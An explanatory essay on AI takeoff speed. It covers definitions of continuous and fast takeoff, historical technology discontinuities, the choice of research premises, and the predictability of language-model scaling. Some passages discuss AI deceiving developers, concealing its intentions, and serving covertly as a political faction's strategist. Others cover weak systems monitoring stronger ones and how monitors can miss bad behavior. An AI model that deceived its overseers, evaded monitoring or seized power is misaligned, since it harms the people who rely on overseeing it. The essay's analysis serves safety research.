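# Choosing a working premise about AI takeoff speed for safety research

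## What do "continuous" and "fast" takeoff mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long that period will last, or whether progress will be gradual or sudden. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI systems from doing grave harm, have disagreed about this since at least 2007, but they still have to choose their projects. In 2019 one of them wrote that he assumed gradual progress because he had no model that predicted a fast takeoff, though he knew many colleagues still expected one. Whether his reasoning was sound depends partly on what "continuous" and "fast" mean, and the field has used these terms in several incompatible ways.

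Takeoff is the period between AI reaching about the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and AI becoming so capable that people can no longer follow what it does. AGI is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can't do other cognitive work such as bookkeeping. A single system that could keep accounts and write a newsletter as well as people do would be much closer.

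The exact wording of such definitions can change forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and people then checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in many domains. It also reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which two similar-sounding milestones had median dates 69 years apart: 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for full automation of labor.

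Safety researchers also borrow terms for how people form such judgments. An inside view is a judgment based on one's own model of how something works, while an outside view is based on the record of similar cases or on what other informed people think. A couple planning a new kitchen might add up the time for plumbing, tiling and cupboards and estimate six weeks (the inside view), although their neighbors' kitchens all took four months (the outside view). A working premise is a proposition that someone plans by, whether or not they are confident that it is true. The couple might arrange to cook elsewhere for four months while still believing the work will take six weeks.

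### Duration, jumps and concentration

Much of the confusion comes from using one word to answer three questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether it contains a jump, and whether one project gets far ahead of all the others. In the oldest picture, which Eliezer Yudkowsky called "foom" or hard takeoff, a single system improves itself so quickly that it soon outstrips the world's ability to control it. Takeoff in this picture is short, contains a jump, and puts one project far ahead.

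A takeoff can be very fast even if no single project pulls ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that no project, or small set of projects, would outstrip the rest of the world. But as Barnett (2020) notes in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Hanson also thought that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months. Readers often took him to be predicting slow change instead.

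Power can also become concentrated without a jump. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Barnett gives the example of rifles, which became slightly more accurate each decade and never leapt forward, as far as he could tell. Nations rich enough to manufacture them still held a large strategic advantage over nations that were not. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) argues by analogy with historical cases that the same could happen with AI, though Kokotajlo called his argument at best one among many.

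Duration and jumps come apart as well. Generative adversarial networks, a type of AI that produces images, made crude black-and-white faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. Barnett points out that each paper in between made minor improvements on the last and used more computing power, and that no project at any point leapt ahead by a wide margin. Four years is short, yet the progress was continuous. The same combinations are open to takeoff:

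| | Long in calendar time | Short in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous (no jump) | Each system is moderately better than the last, over decades | The same moderate steps follow one another within months |
| Discontinuous (a jump) | One system lands far above the earlier trend, and decades then pass before AI is far beyond people | One system goes from about human level to far beyond it within days |

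In a continuous takeoff, each AI system is only moderately better than earlier ones, as expected from the computing power, data and research effort that go into making it. A fast takeoff is one that takes little calendar time. Many authors before about 2020 called continuous takeoff "slow" or "soft" and used "fast" for a takeoff with a jump. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a continuous takeoff can take less time than one with a jump. In a continuous takeoff, useful AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas a sharp jump tends to mean that nobody applied AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

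### Ways to measure takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to strong superintelligence, which he defined as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal." A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* explain that duration matters because it limits which responses are feasible. For example, governments would have time to react to a takeoff that lasted decades, but not to one that lasted an afternoon.

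Both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to date. Tobias Baumann, whose view Barnett includes in his catalogue, expects AI to pass people in some domains and not in others, so there is no single moment of "human level" from which to measure. He would instead track the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy still measures an interval, but with different endpoints. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Neither Bostrom's classes nor Davidson's interval shows whether there is a jump, since a five-year takeoff might consist of sixty small steps or of one leap with long waits on either side.

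The usual way to measure jumps comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above what people would have expected from extrapolating its past. The size of the jump is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrive at once. If a measure has been rising by *g* points a year and a new system lands *d* points above the trend, the jump is *d/g* years. For example, a 2007 jump in computer chess was worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts excludes the moment when a quantity first rises from zero, because otherwise the first scooter of any brand would count as an infinite jump in the number of scooters of that brand.

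The weak point is the word "expected." AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment to decide how to extend a trend, and Barnett shows how much that choice matters. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before. Someone who extrapolated from the 1700s would not have predicted the industrial revolution and would have had to call it a discontinuity, while someone who looked at a longer record of accelerating growth might call it a continuation of the trend.

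In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a third kind of definition, based on world economic output. Takeoff is slow if output finishes doubling over a four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles (and, likewise, if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one). Otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent recently, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. Barnett adds that the definition leaves room for a third outcome, in which output never doubles within a year.

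Past growth may not always have met this test. In a study for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for any doubling in *n* years that had no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Records are sparse for the older period, which includes the start of farming.

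A takeoff can also count as "fast" by Christiano's test when AI itself has made no jump, which is the point of the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. A reply beneath it, apparently from Christiano, works through a simple case. Suppose AI can do exactly what people do, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, world output first doubles in a single year when AI output starts that year at 1 unit too, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01, so the total almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete that doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

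If AI output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output (1.125 units become 2.25). AI added little more than 12 percent to the world economy in the four years before that, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI output grew by the same factor every year. The reply lists reasons to expect something slower in practice, chiefly that people and AI are more productive together than the sum of their separate outputs implies. Its author had once given fast takeoff a 30 percent chance by this test and now gave it 40 to 50 percent. Almost all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary, and he put less than 10 percent on anything like "teleportation," so his probability of "fast" takeoff depends heavily on the definition.

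Kokotajlo's main objection is that output may accelerate too late to be useful. Growth and the point of no return, his name for the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, are both effects of AI capabilities, but they may depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, yet it might be worth the money as the hidden strategist of a political faction. Automating the world economy means building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years longer than seizing power. Kokotajlo cites European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on what looked like its ancient trend and did not pick up much until around 1850. He grants that none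 of this is conclusive and that the point of no return could come after growth accelerates.

Yudkowsky went further in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the transcript of an online exchange about Christiano's essay. He expected economic growth to stay near 5 percent a year until the world ends abruptly, because he thought regulation and slow adoption would keep output on its existing trend. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference once design is no longer what delays the vaccine.

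These objections are strong reasons not to wait for growth figures before acting, but they matter less if the test is used only to state in advance what sort of world one expects. Kokotajlo would define slow takeoff by what matters for safety, such as whether small failures come before catastrophic ones and whether many projects share the lead. His definition fits the purpose better but is much harder to check, as he concedes.

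### Smooth against inputs, steep against the calendar

Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, distinguishes two curves that look identical from a distance. One is a true step, which goes from low to high with nothing in between. The other is a very steep slope, which, seen up close, has intermediate points all the way up. He thinks many arguments about takeoff come down to which of the two people expect.

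Whether progress looks like a sudden jump may depend on the horizontal axis. Suppose an AI system's ability rises by one grade with each tenfold increase in its inputs, and the first increase takes ten years, the second two years and the third two months. Ability rises in a straight line when plotted against inputs, on a scale where each tenfold increase takes up the same width. When plotted against time, it rises slowly for years and then very steeply. Kulveit points out that the jump made by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, is much less pronounced when plotted against learning effort than against real time. The reverse can also happen. A commenter on his post described an AI that learns to improve itself on a fixed supply of computing power. Its ability would rise vertically when plotted against computing power, but might still rise smoothly over time.

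Yudkowsky argues that because people can choose the axes, somebody can always find a smooth curve afterwards. He told Christiano that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, and it produced nothing of practical interest. A claim of continuity is therefore meaningful only if its author names the quantity beforehand and the quantity matters. Kulveit agrees that the quantity must matter, and replied to a similar comment that the dispute is about jumps in the dimensions that people care about.

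Even if progress is continuous in the right quantity, it may be too fast for continuity to help. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, observes that the face of Mount Everest is gradual and continuous from one millimeter to the next, but nobody would want to ski down it. A commenter raised the problem with Kulveit, using the example of a training run that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that this still differs from a discontinuous jump, because the developers choose whether to continue training and could stop partway if their oversight system were fast enough. The commenter doubted that even a year or two would be enough, since competition would rule out a pause and the hard safety problems would have no quick fixes. Kulveit's answer holds only if someone is monitoring the right measure and is free to stop the training.

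### Why the choice matters for safety work

If systems improve gradually, researchers can try their safety methods on weaker systems first. Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a model for deception as it trains. On a continuous path, they should find a model that deceives badly, and be able to learn from it, before they face one that deceives well. They can also use systems they already trust to monitor slightly stronger ones. Barnett expects failures in this case to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than a sudden seizure of power, and he concludes that safety researchers should focus on problems that people can't fix as they arise. If one system instead far surpasses everything before it, researchers may have learned little about it from weaker systems, and its developers may have to get its goals right the first time. A researcher who plans for the wrong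 case can spend years on methods that don't carry over. Continuous progress can also end badly. Kulveit describes worlds in which people align each human-level system almost perfectly but still end up powerless and unable to understand what is happening around them.

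## Is lacking a model of fast takeoff a good reason not to build research on it?

The 2019 remark comes from a thread on LessWrong, an online forum where safety researchers discuss AI risk. A user called SoerenMind started the thread, *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, about 14 months after Christiano and AI Impacts had each published criticisms of the usual arguments for fast takeoff. SoerenMind had seen no convincing rebuttal, and none from an established researcher that was longer than a comment. SoerenMind asked whether the debate was over, nobody had found time to reply, or the subject was too hard to explain. The answer mattered because the likelihood of a jump affects which policy and safety work should come first.

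One of the replies was probably by Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, who also commented elsewhere in the thread. "Most of my work now takes continuous takeoff as a premise," he wrote. He basically believed the arguments for continuous takeoff but had not fully accepted their conclusion, out of regard for those who disagreed. He and SoerenMind both used "fast" to mean a takeoff with a jump.

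The reply distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher's own arguments make continuous takeoff 90 percent likely. After giving some weight to colleagues who disagree, the researcher arrives at an all-things-considered view of 75 percent. When planning experiments, the researcher simply assumes that takeoff will be continuous. The researcher can consistently hold all three positions.

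### The missing steps

Shah gave his reason, the lack of an inside-view model of a fast takeoff, in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument might go like this:

1. To do useful research on a scenario, a researcher needs a mechanism: an account of how the scenario would unfold, with enough detail to work out what to test and what would count as success.
2. Shah has a mechanism for continuous takeoff.
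3. He has none for a takeoff with a jump.
4. So he should plan his research as if takeoff will be continuous.

Shah wrote that he lacked a model that *predicts* a fast takeoff, but research doesn't always need a prediction. Engineers can't predict when an earthquake will strike a city, but they know a lot about how shaking damages buildings and can test designs against it. Similarly, a safety researcher could have no idea why AI would jump and still know something about how a jump would affect a particular safety method. The argument is stronger if Shah lacks a useful account of what would happen after a jump, so the numbered version uses that reading instead of his original wording.

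### Planning by something one may not believe

Philosophers distinguish believing a proposition from accepting it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can't choose what they believe, but they can choose what they accept. For example, a defense lawyer can build her case on her client's innocence while suspecting that he is guilty.

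Michael Bratman argued in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) that what a person accepts can reasonably change from one task to another. In one of his examples, someone planning a building project assumes that costs will come in at the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be so bad. If a friend offered a bet on the final bill, the same person would use the most likely figure.

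On this view, Shah can design experiments that assume continuous takeoff without being certain of it. But he can't assume it for every other question, such as whether a government should prepare for a jump. His results also depend on the assumption. If a monitoring method passes every test on gradually improving systems, he has learned only that it works if takeoff is continuous.

Shah also differs from Bratman's builder, who assumes the worse outcome to be safe. For Shah, continuous takeoff is the better outcome. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded that August, he gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people who focus on the long-term future. Gradual takeoff was his most important reason. Because his premise is not the cautious one, he has to defend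 it by arguing that it leads to more useful work.

Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* (2018) offers such a defense. Fleisher argues that a scientist can reasonably commit to developing and defending a theory without believing it, partly because inquiry goes better when scientists pursue competing theories than when they all pursue the most likely one. This argument supports Shah, but it equally supports a colleague who plans for a jump, and it supports Shah less if no such colleague exists. Such colleagues existed in 2019. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group, replied in the thread that people at MIRI were the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff and had not come to accept Christiano's view.

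Shah mostly believed in continuous takeoff already, so adopting it as a premise only meant setting aside his remaining doubt. A later interview, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, gives a clearer example of working from a premise he wasn't convinced of. By then he was head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to the interviewer, Robert Wiblin. Shah said that no argument had convinced him that AI would by default end up with catastrophically wrong goals. He worked on the problem because the arguments made it plausible, which he thought was enough to justify a significant amount of effort.

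This looks like a double standard. If a plausible danger deserves effort even when nobody can show that it will happen, then a plausible jump should have deserved his effort in 2019. The best answer is that he could see how to work on wrong goals, for instance by looking for deception in existing systems, but had no comparable way to work on a jump. A plausible danger is worth someone's effort, but a particular researcher may have no useful way to work on it.

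### How good is the mechanism for continuous takeoff?

Shah told AI Impacts that nearly every extinction scenario he could imagine involved an AI deceiving people, and that he would be very surprised if nobody had seen such deception earlier in a less harmful case. This resembles Kulveit's picture of developers who catch clumsy deception before they face skilled deception. The mechanism is enough to suggest experiments in which a researcher looks for deception in current systems, tries to remove its cause, and checks whether the next system still deceives.

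Continuity makes it more likely that a mild failure comes before a lethal one, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognize the mild failure or fix its cause. The interviewers asked Shah whether developers might just patch the symptom and carry on. He replied that a great deal of research on fairness followed once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. They also asked whether developers might mistake deception for an ordinary error. He found that possibility strange but had no particular argument against it.

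The fairness example is only modest support, because an unfair system isn't trying to hide its unfairness. Some skeptics doubt that there will be a useful middle stage. They imagine that each system will be either too weak for the serious problems to arise or clever enough to hide its intentions until it is too late. Shah's mechanism may therefore be wrong, but it is still testable, as the argument requires, because researchers can look for clumsy deceivers.

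### Is there really no mechanism for a jump?

Possible causes of a jump are easy to name. The post *takes on takeoff* includes the case of "3 hackers in a basement" who invent AGI with a technique that nobody else had thought of or managed to make work. How abrupt this would be depends partly on whether the technique works very well at once or needs time to scale up. Lukas Gloor, answering SoerenMind, suggested that knowing how to learn might be an all-or-nothing ability, so an AI just above some threshold could get far more out of the internet than one just below it.

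Naming a cause doesn't yet give a researcher much to test. As *takes on takeoff* points out, people can't reason in advance about how a discontinuity will change a system's alignment (roughly, whether its goals match what people want) or use the discontinuity as a warning shot.

Lacking a model of a jump is only weak evidence that a jump is unlikely. A jump is by definition unexpected, so researchers would probably have poor models of it even if it were two years away. The lack of a model is much better evidence that work on a jump will be hard to target, and Shah's argument depends only on this point.

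### Objections to requiring a model

Researchers who study only the scenarios they can model might be looking where the work is easier instead of where the danger is. Failures of ordinary machine-learning systems are easier to think about than an AI that rapidly improves itself, but solving them is no protection if the self-improving AI arrives and nobody has a plan for it.

The man in the joke is foolish because he knows the keys are somewhere else, whereas a researcher who thinks continuous takeoff is more likely has good reason to start with it. Research on a jump may also achieve nothing without a model of one. But working out what a jump would be like is itself research, and someone can begin it without already having a mechanism. Shah's argument therefore justifies spending most of one's time on continuous takeoff, but not ignoring the search for a model of the alternative.

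A researcher who has no model of a jump could borrow one, as people do when they join a laboratory and work on somebody else's theory. But the researcher then has to make hundreds of small decisions that the theory's author never wrote down. A new member of a laboratory can ask the author about them, but a reader of a forum comment usually can't, and in 2019 there was little else to read. Gloor warned that he had never tried his ideas out on anyone, and Bensinger said that MIRI had not had time to write a full response. Even so, Gloor's suggestion is specific enough to inspire an experiment in which researchers give the same library to a series of slightly more capable systems and see whether the benefit rises gradually or jumps at some point. Shah could fairly say in 2019 that he had nothing ready to borrow, but each researcher has to check again as people publish more.

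Worst-case research raises a more serious problem, because it doesn't require any forecast of takeoff. In his version, described in *My research methodology*, Christiano proposes an algorithm for training a safe AI and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces an AI that is egregiously misaligned. If the details of the story contradict one another, he tries different ones. If the story is consistent, he looks for a new algorithm or adds an assumption. Because the algorithm is supposed to work even in simple or extreme toy cases, he can study those cases now, without knowing what future AI will look like or how quickly it will advance.

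Christiano guessed that this approach had a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy that *looks* as if it works, one that he and his colleagues could think of no plausible way to make go badly wrong. If the search failed, he expected to find simple cases where misalignment seemed inevitable, which would also be useful to know. Although he was a leading critic of the arguments for a jump, he chose a method that would not fail merely because one occurred.

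In Shah's defense, worst-case research does rely on a mechanism, though it describes how a particular algorithm fails, not how takeoff unfolds. The method also has weaknesses. Researchers may overlook a failure because they lack imagination, and there may be no algorithm that survives every case. They could also reject a method that would have worked in the real world. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) adds that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and should be clear about which one they have. Someone who does it because an AI might search for flaws can't tolerate any gaps, whereas someone who does it to simplify the problem can relax the assumption later.

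Even so, some useful research, such as theoretical work on toy cases, doesn't need a mechanism for takeoff. Most experiments on present systems do need one, because the researcher has to assume that the results will carry over to later systems.

There may also be less of a model behind continuous takeoff than the argument suggests. People often expect continuity simply because technologies usually work badly before they work well. If that is only a default assumption, Shah has no more of a model for continuous takeoff than for a jump. A default can still be enough to guide research, because as long as progress is smooth, tests on today's systems are informative about the next ones, even if no one can explain why it is smooth. But the default needs evidence, and Shah's lack of a model for a jump doesn't provide it.

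Finally, a premise may slowly turn into a belief. After five years of planning for continuous takeoff, a researcher has colleagues, papers and perhaps a salary that depend on the premise. Critics of the field think this is already happening. They describe researchers who readily agree, when asked, that AI methods might change radically before superintelligence, but who answer every other question about the future as if the methods won't.

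A group that spends five years preparing for a jump will face the same pressure as one that assumes continuous takeoff. A researcher can resist it by writing down a probability separately from the research plan and revising that probability when new evidence appears. Talking regularly with someone who works from the opposite premise also helps. These habits may not be enough, but without a premise, researchers couldn't plan most experiments.

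### A researcher who gives a jump 25 percent

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25 percent chance of a discontinuous takeoff but can't name an experiment that would help with one. That estimate isn't extreme. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano's own estimate for fast takeoff, by his output-based test, was somewhat higher.

Suppose a researcher thinks continuous takeoff is 75% likely and a jump is 25% likely, and that a year of well-aimed work is worth 1 unit if takeoff goes the way they planned for and nothing otherwise. A year of work on continuous takeoff is then worth 0.75 units on average. A year of well-aimed work on a jump would be worth 0.25 units, but without a model of a jump, the researcher would be guessing what to do. If one guess in twenty were relevant, the year would be worth 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125 units, one-sixtieth as much as a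 year on continuous takeoff. Even if useful work did ten times as much good in a world with a jump, the guesswork would be worth only a sixth as much. The researcher should therefore plan most experiments around continuous takeoff, even while taking a jump seriously.

It might still be worth taking a month to look for a better idea. Suppose useful work does four times as much good if there is a jump. A well-aimed project would then be worth 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit a year, compared with 0.75 for the current plan. A month of searching gives up a twelfth of 0.75, or 0.0625 units. If the search has a one-in-ten chance of success, its expected gain is 0.025 units a year, which makes up for the lost month after two and a half years. But if useful work did less than three times as much good in a world with a jump, even a successful search wouldn't give the researcher a reason to switch.

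The search may also be easier than it looks, because the researcher doesn't need to explain why a jump would happen. The researcher could, for example, have a weak AI system monitor a slightly stronger one, then one two generations ahead, then three, and record the gap at which the monitor starts to miss bad behavior. A method that still works at five generations is worth developing whether or not a jump happens, but one that fails at two is a poor choice if there is any serious chance of a jump. The experiment can't rule out a new technique that fails in ways none of these systems do, but it would let the researcher choose between projects that looked equally good under the premise of continuous takeoff.

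The researcher's forecast remains 25 percent. If a funder asks whether anyone should be preparing for a jump, the researcher should report that number, even if every experiment in the lab assumes no jump will occur.

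## How strong is the case that AI progress will stay smooth?

Many people expect AI to improve gradually because most technologies have. Christiano turned that expectation into an argument in 2018, and it remains the best-known case for continuous takeoff. It has four steps:

1. AI that could do most of what people do would be extremely valuable, so many groups will try to build it.
2. A slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to build than the thing itself. If many groups are trying, one of them will build the worse version first.
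3. A slightly worse version of an AI that transforms the world would change the world nearly as much.
4. So before anyone builds AI that transforms the world, someone will build AI that nearly does.

The same reasoning applies to the AI that nearly transforms the world, and to the one before it. If the argument is right, transformative AI will follow a long series of improving systems, not just a single prototype.

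This argument would work equally well for solar panels or rockets, so history can test it. Christiano thought its record was very good, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Physics gave specific reasons to expect a jump in the power of explosives, and he had seen no equally strong reasons to expect one in AI. For example, when people suggested that AI might take off by improving itself, he answered that an AI that improves itself slowly would come first.

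The argument also allows for new inventions. Christiano later explained that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, nobody pays attention until it pulls ahead, so it seems to appear suddenly. In a big field, people notice and invest while it is still behind, so they can watch the gap narrow smoothly. His examples include solar power, digital computers and deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He made an exception for large private projects that stay secret for a while. After 20 person-years of secret work, progress that insiders saw as gradual looks like a jump to outsiders. Those outsiders include safety researchers who don't work at a leading AI company.

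The third step is the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky objected that a technology can have nearly all the ingredients of its successor and almost none of its effect. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Whether AI has a threshold like this, where the last few ingredients produce most of the effect, depends on how intelligence works, but the history of technology gives some idea of how common such thresholds are.

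### Jumps in past technologies

The most thorough count is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers gathered inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each invention, they chose a measure and looked for historical data on it. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

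The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate. They recorded every jump of more than ten years and judged it "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of which were worth at least a century. Twenty of the 38 trends had one or more. But many of these trends were so noisy or sparse that a large departure from the best-fitting line was not very surprising. Only ten events caused a jump that was both robust and worth at least a century:

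| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
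| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

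These figures depend on the shape of the curve the researchers extended. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that headed toward infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the same ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) gives the example of transatlantic flight. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but its range was far too short. Planes became faster every year without affecting the transatlantic speed record, and when one finally had the range, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

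The missile's jump was similar. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to succeed was therefore certain to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than plane speeds could have predicted the jump. For AI, this means smooth progress in the ingredients doesn't guarantee smooth progress in what people care about, but someone who tracks the right ingredient may have some warning of a jump.

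### From a list of jumps to a probability

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had a robust jump of at least a century, but that share is a poor estimate of the chance of such a jump in AI. The researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. There is also a smaller error in the other direction, because they followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

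Nuño Sempere used a broader sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He judged that 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had shown a "big" discontinuity. He reasoned that if a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the figure would fall to 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

Shah thought the probability of a jump in AI progress should be well below 24 percent, perhaps as low as 5 percent before allowing for the chance that this way of reasoning was wrong. He saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind nuclear weapons, and he thought researchers might already have made the easy discoveries in 60 years of work. He also noted that a jump near human level is a much more specific event than a jump at any point in a technology's history.

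That last point affects which of AI Impacts' figures to use. On average, each trend had a robust century-sized jump about once in a thousand years, so a ten-year takeoff would have a 1 percent chance of containing one. This is probably too low, since such a takeoff would involve far more progress than an ordinary decade in these trends. Grace calculated that about 14 percent of all the progress in these trends happened during such jumps. If "human level" is one point on the way up, 14 percent is the chance that a jump carries AI past it. That figure best matches the question about takeoff, though the choice of trends makes it too high. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common."

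Kokotajlo, who also worked on the AI Impacts study, later complained that the debate, including his own writing, had been too much "reference class tennis." One side offers ships and solar panels as precedents, the other replies with nuclear weapons or the evolution of human intelligence, and neither builds a detailed model of how AI would develop. His own tentative attempts at such models had pushed him toward expecting a fast takeoff, but he thought they were very inadequate.

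The complaint is fair, but precedents can still be useful if they test a mechanism. Christiano's argument relies on progress being smooth when many people are trying to improve the thing being measured. If so, jumps should be more common in qualities that are merely nice to have. AI Impacts' data fit this prediction. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they averaged 4.6 jumps each. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends measured roughly what a product was for, and those had two jumps between them, neither as large as a century of progress at the previous rate. The Paris Gun is an example of a jump in something few people wanted. It fired shells 25 miles into the air, but its payload was small and it was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city.

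This is only weak support, because the groups are small and the researchers sorted the trends loosely. Some cases also fit poorly, such as the transatlantic telegraph. Many people wanted faster messages across the Atlantic, yet the telegraph still caused a jump in speed, though only for short messages. The first cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

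### Can developers predict test scores?

Only two of the trends, the strength of chess programs and the accuracy of image recognition, were about AI. Neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. Language models allow a much more direct test, because developers can train small models, fit a curve to their results, and see whether a larger model's results fall on it.

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how bad its predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power and data. But people use these models for tasks such as writing code and answering questions, so it matters more whether scores on those tasks are also predictable.

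Average test scores are often predictable. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues studied 104 models, the largest about 600 times the size of the smallest. They predicted the loss of two large training runs from experiments that used 300 times less computing power. Predicting the two models' average error across a set of tests to within about a percentage point took larger experiments, which used 20 times less computing power than the full runs. David Owen, in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), got rougher results from broad collections of test questions. His predictions for models trained with ten times more computing power were off by up to 20 percentage points, and scores on individual tasks were often unpredictable.

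*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) studied about 100 publicly available models instead of training new ones. A few underlying abilities explained most of the differences in their test scores. Families of models differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into those abilities, but otherwise followed the same pattern. Scores on simple tests were also enough to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models would perform as agents on tasks with several steps. If sudden leaps in general ability were common, these predictions should have failed more often.

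Individual abilities don't always improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a typical emergent task, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then scores rise steeply.

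Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of scoring method had produced most of these leaps. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, so it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance of a fully correct answer rises only from about 0.1 percent to 3 percent, but it reaches 35 percent when *p* is 0.9 and 74 percent when *p* is 0.97. The model gets steadily better at individual digits, but the ability seems to appear suddenly because the test gives no credit for partly correct answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same contrast in real results, where accuracy jumps while the probability that a model gives to the correct text changes smoothly.

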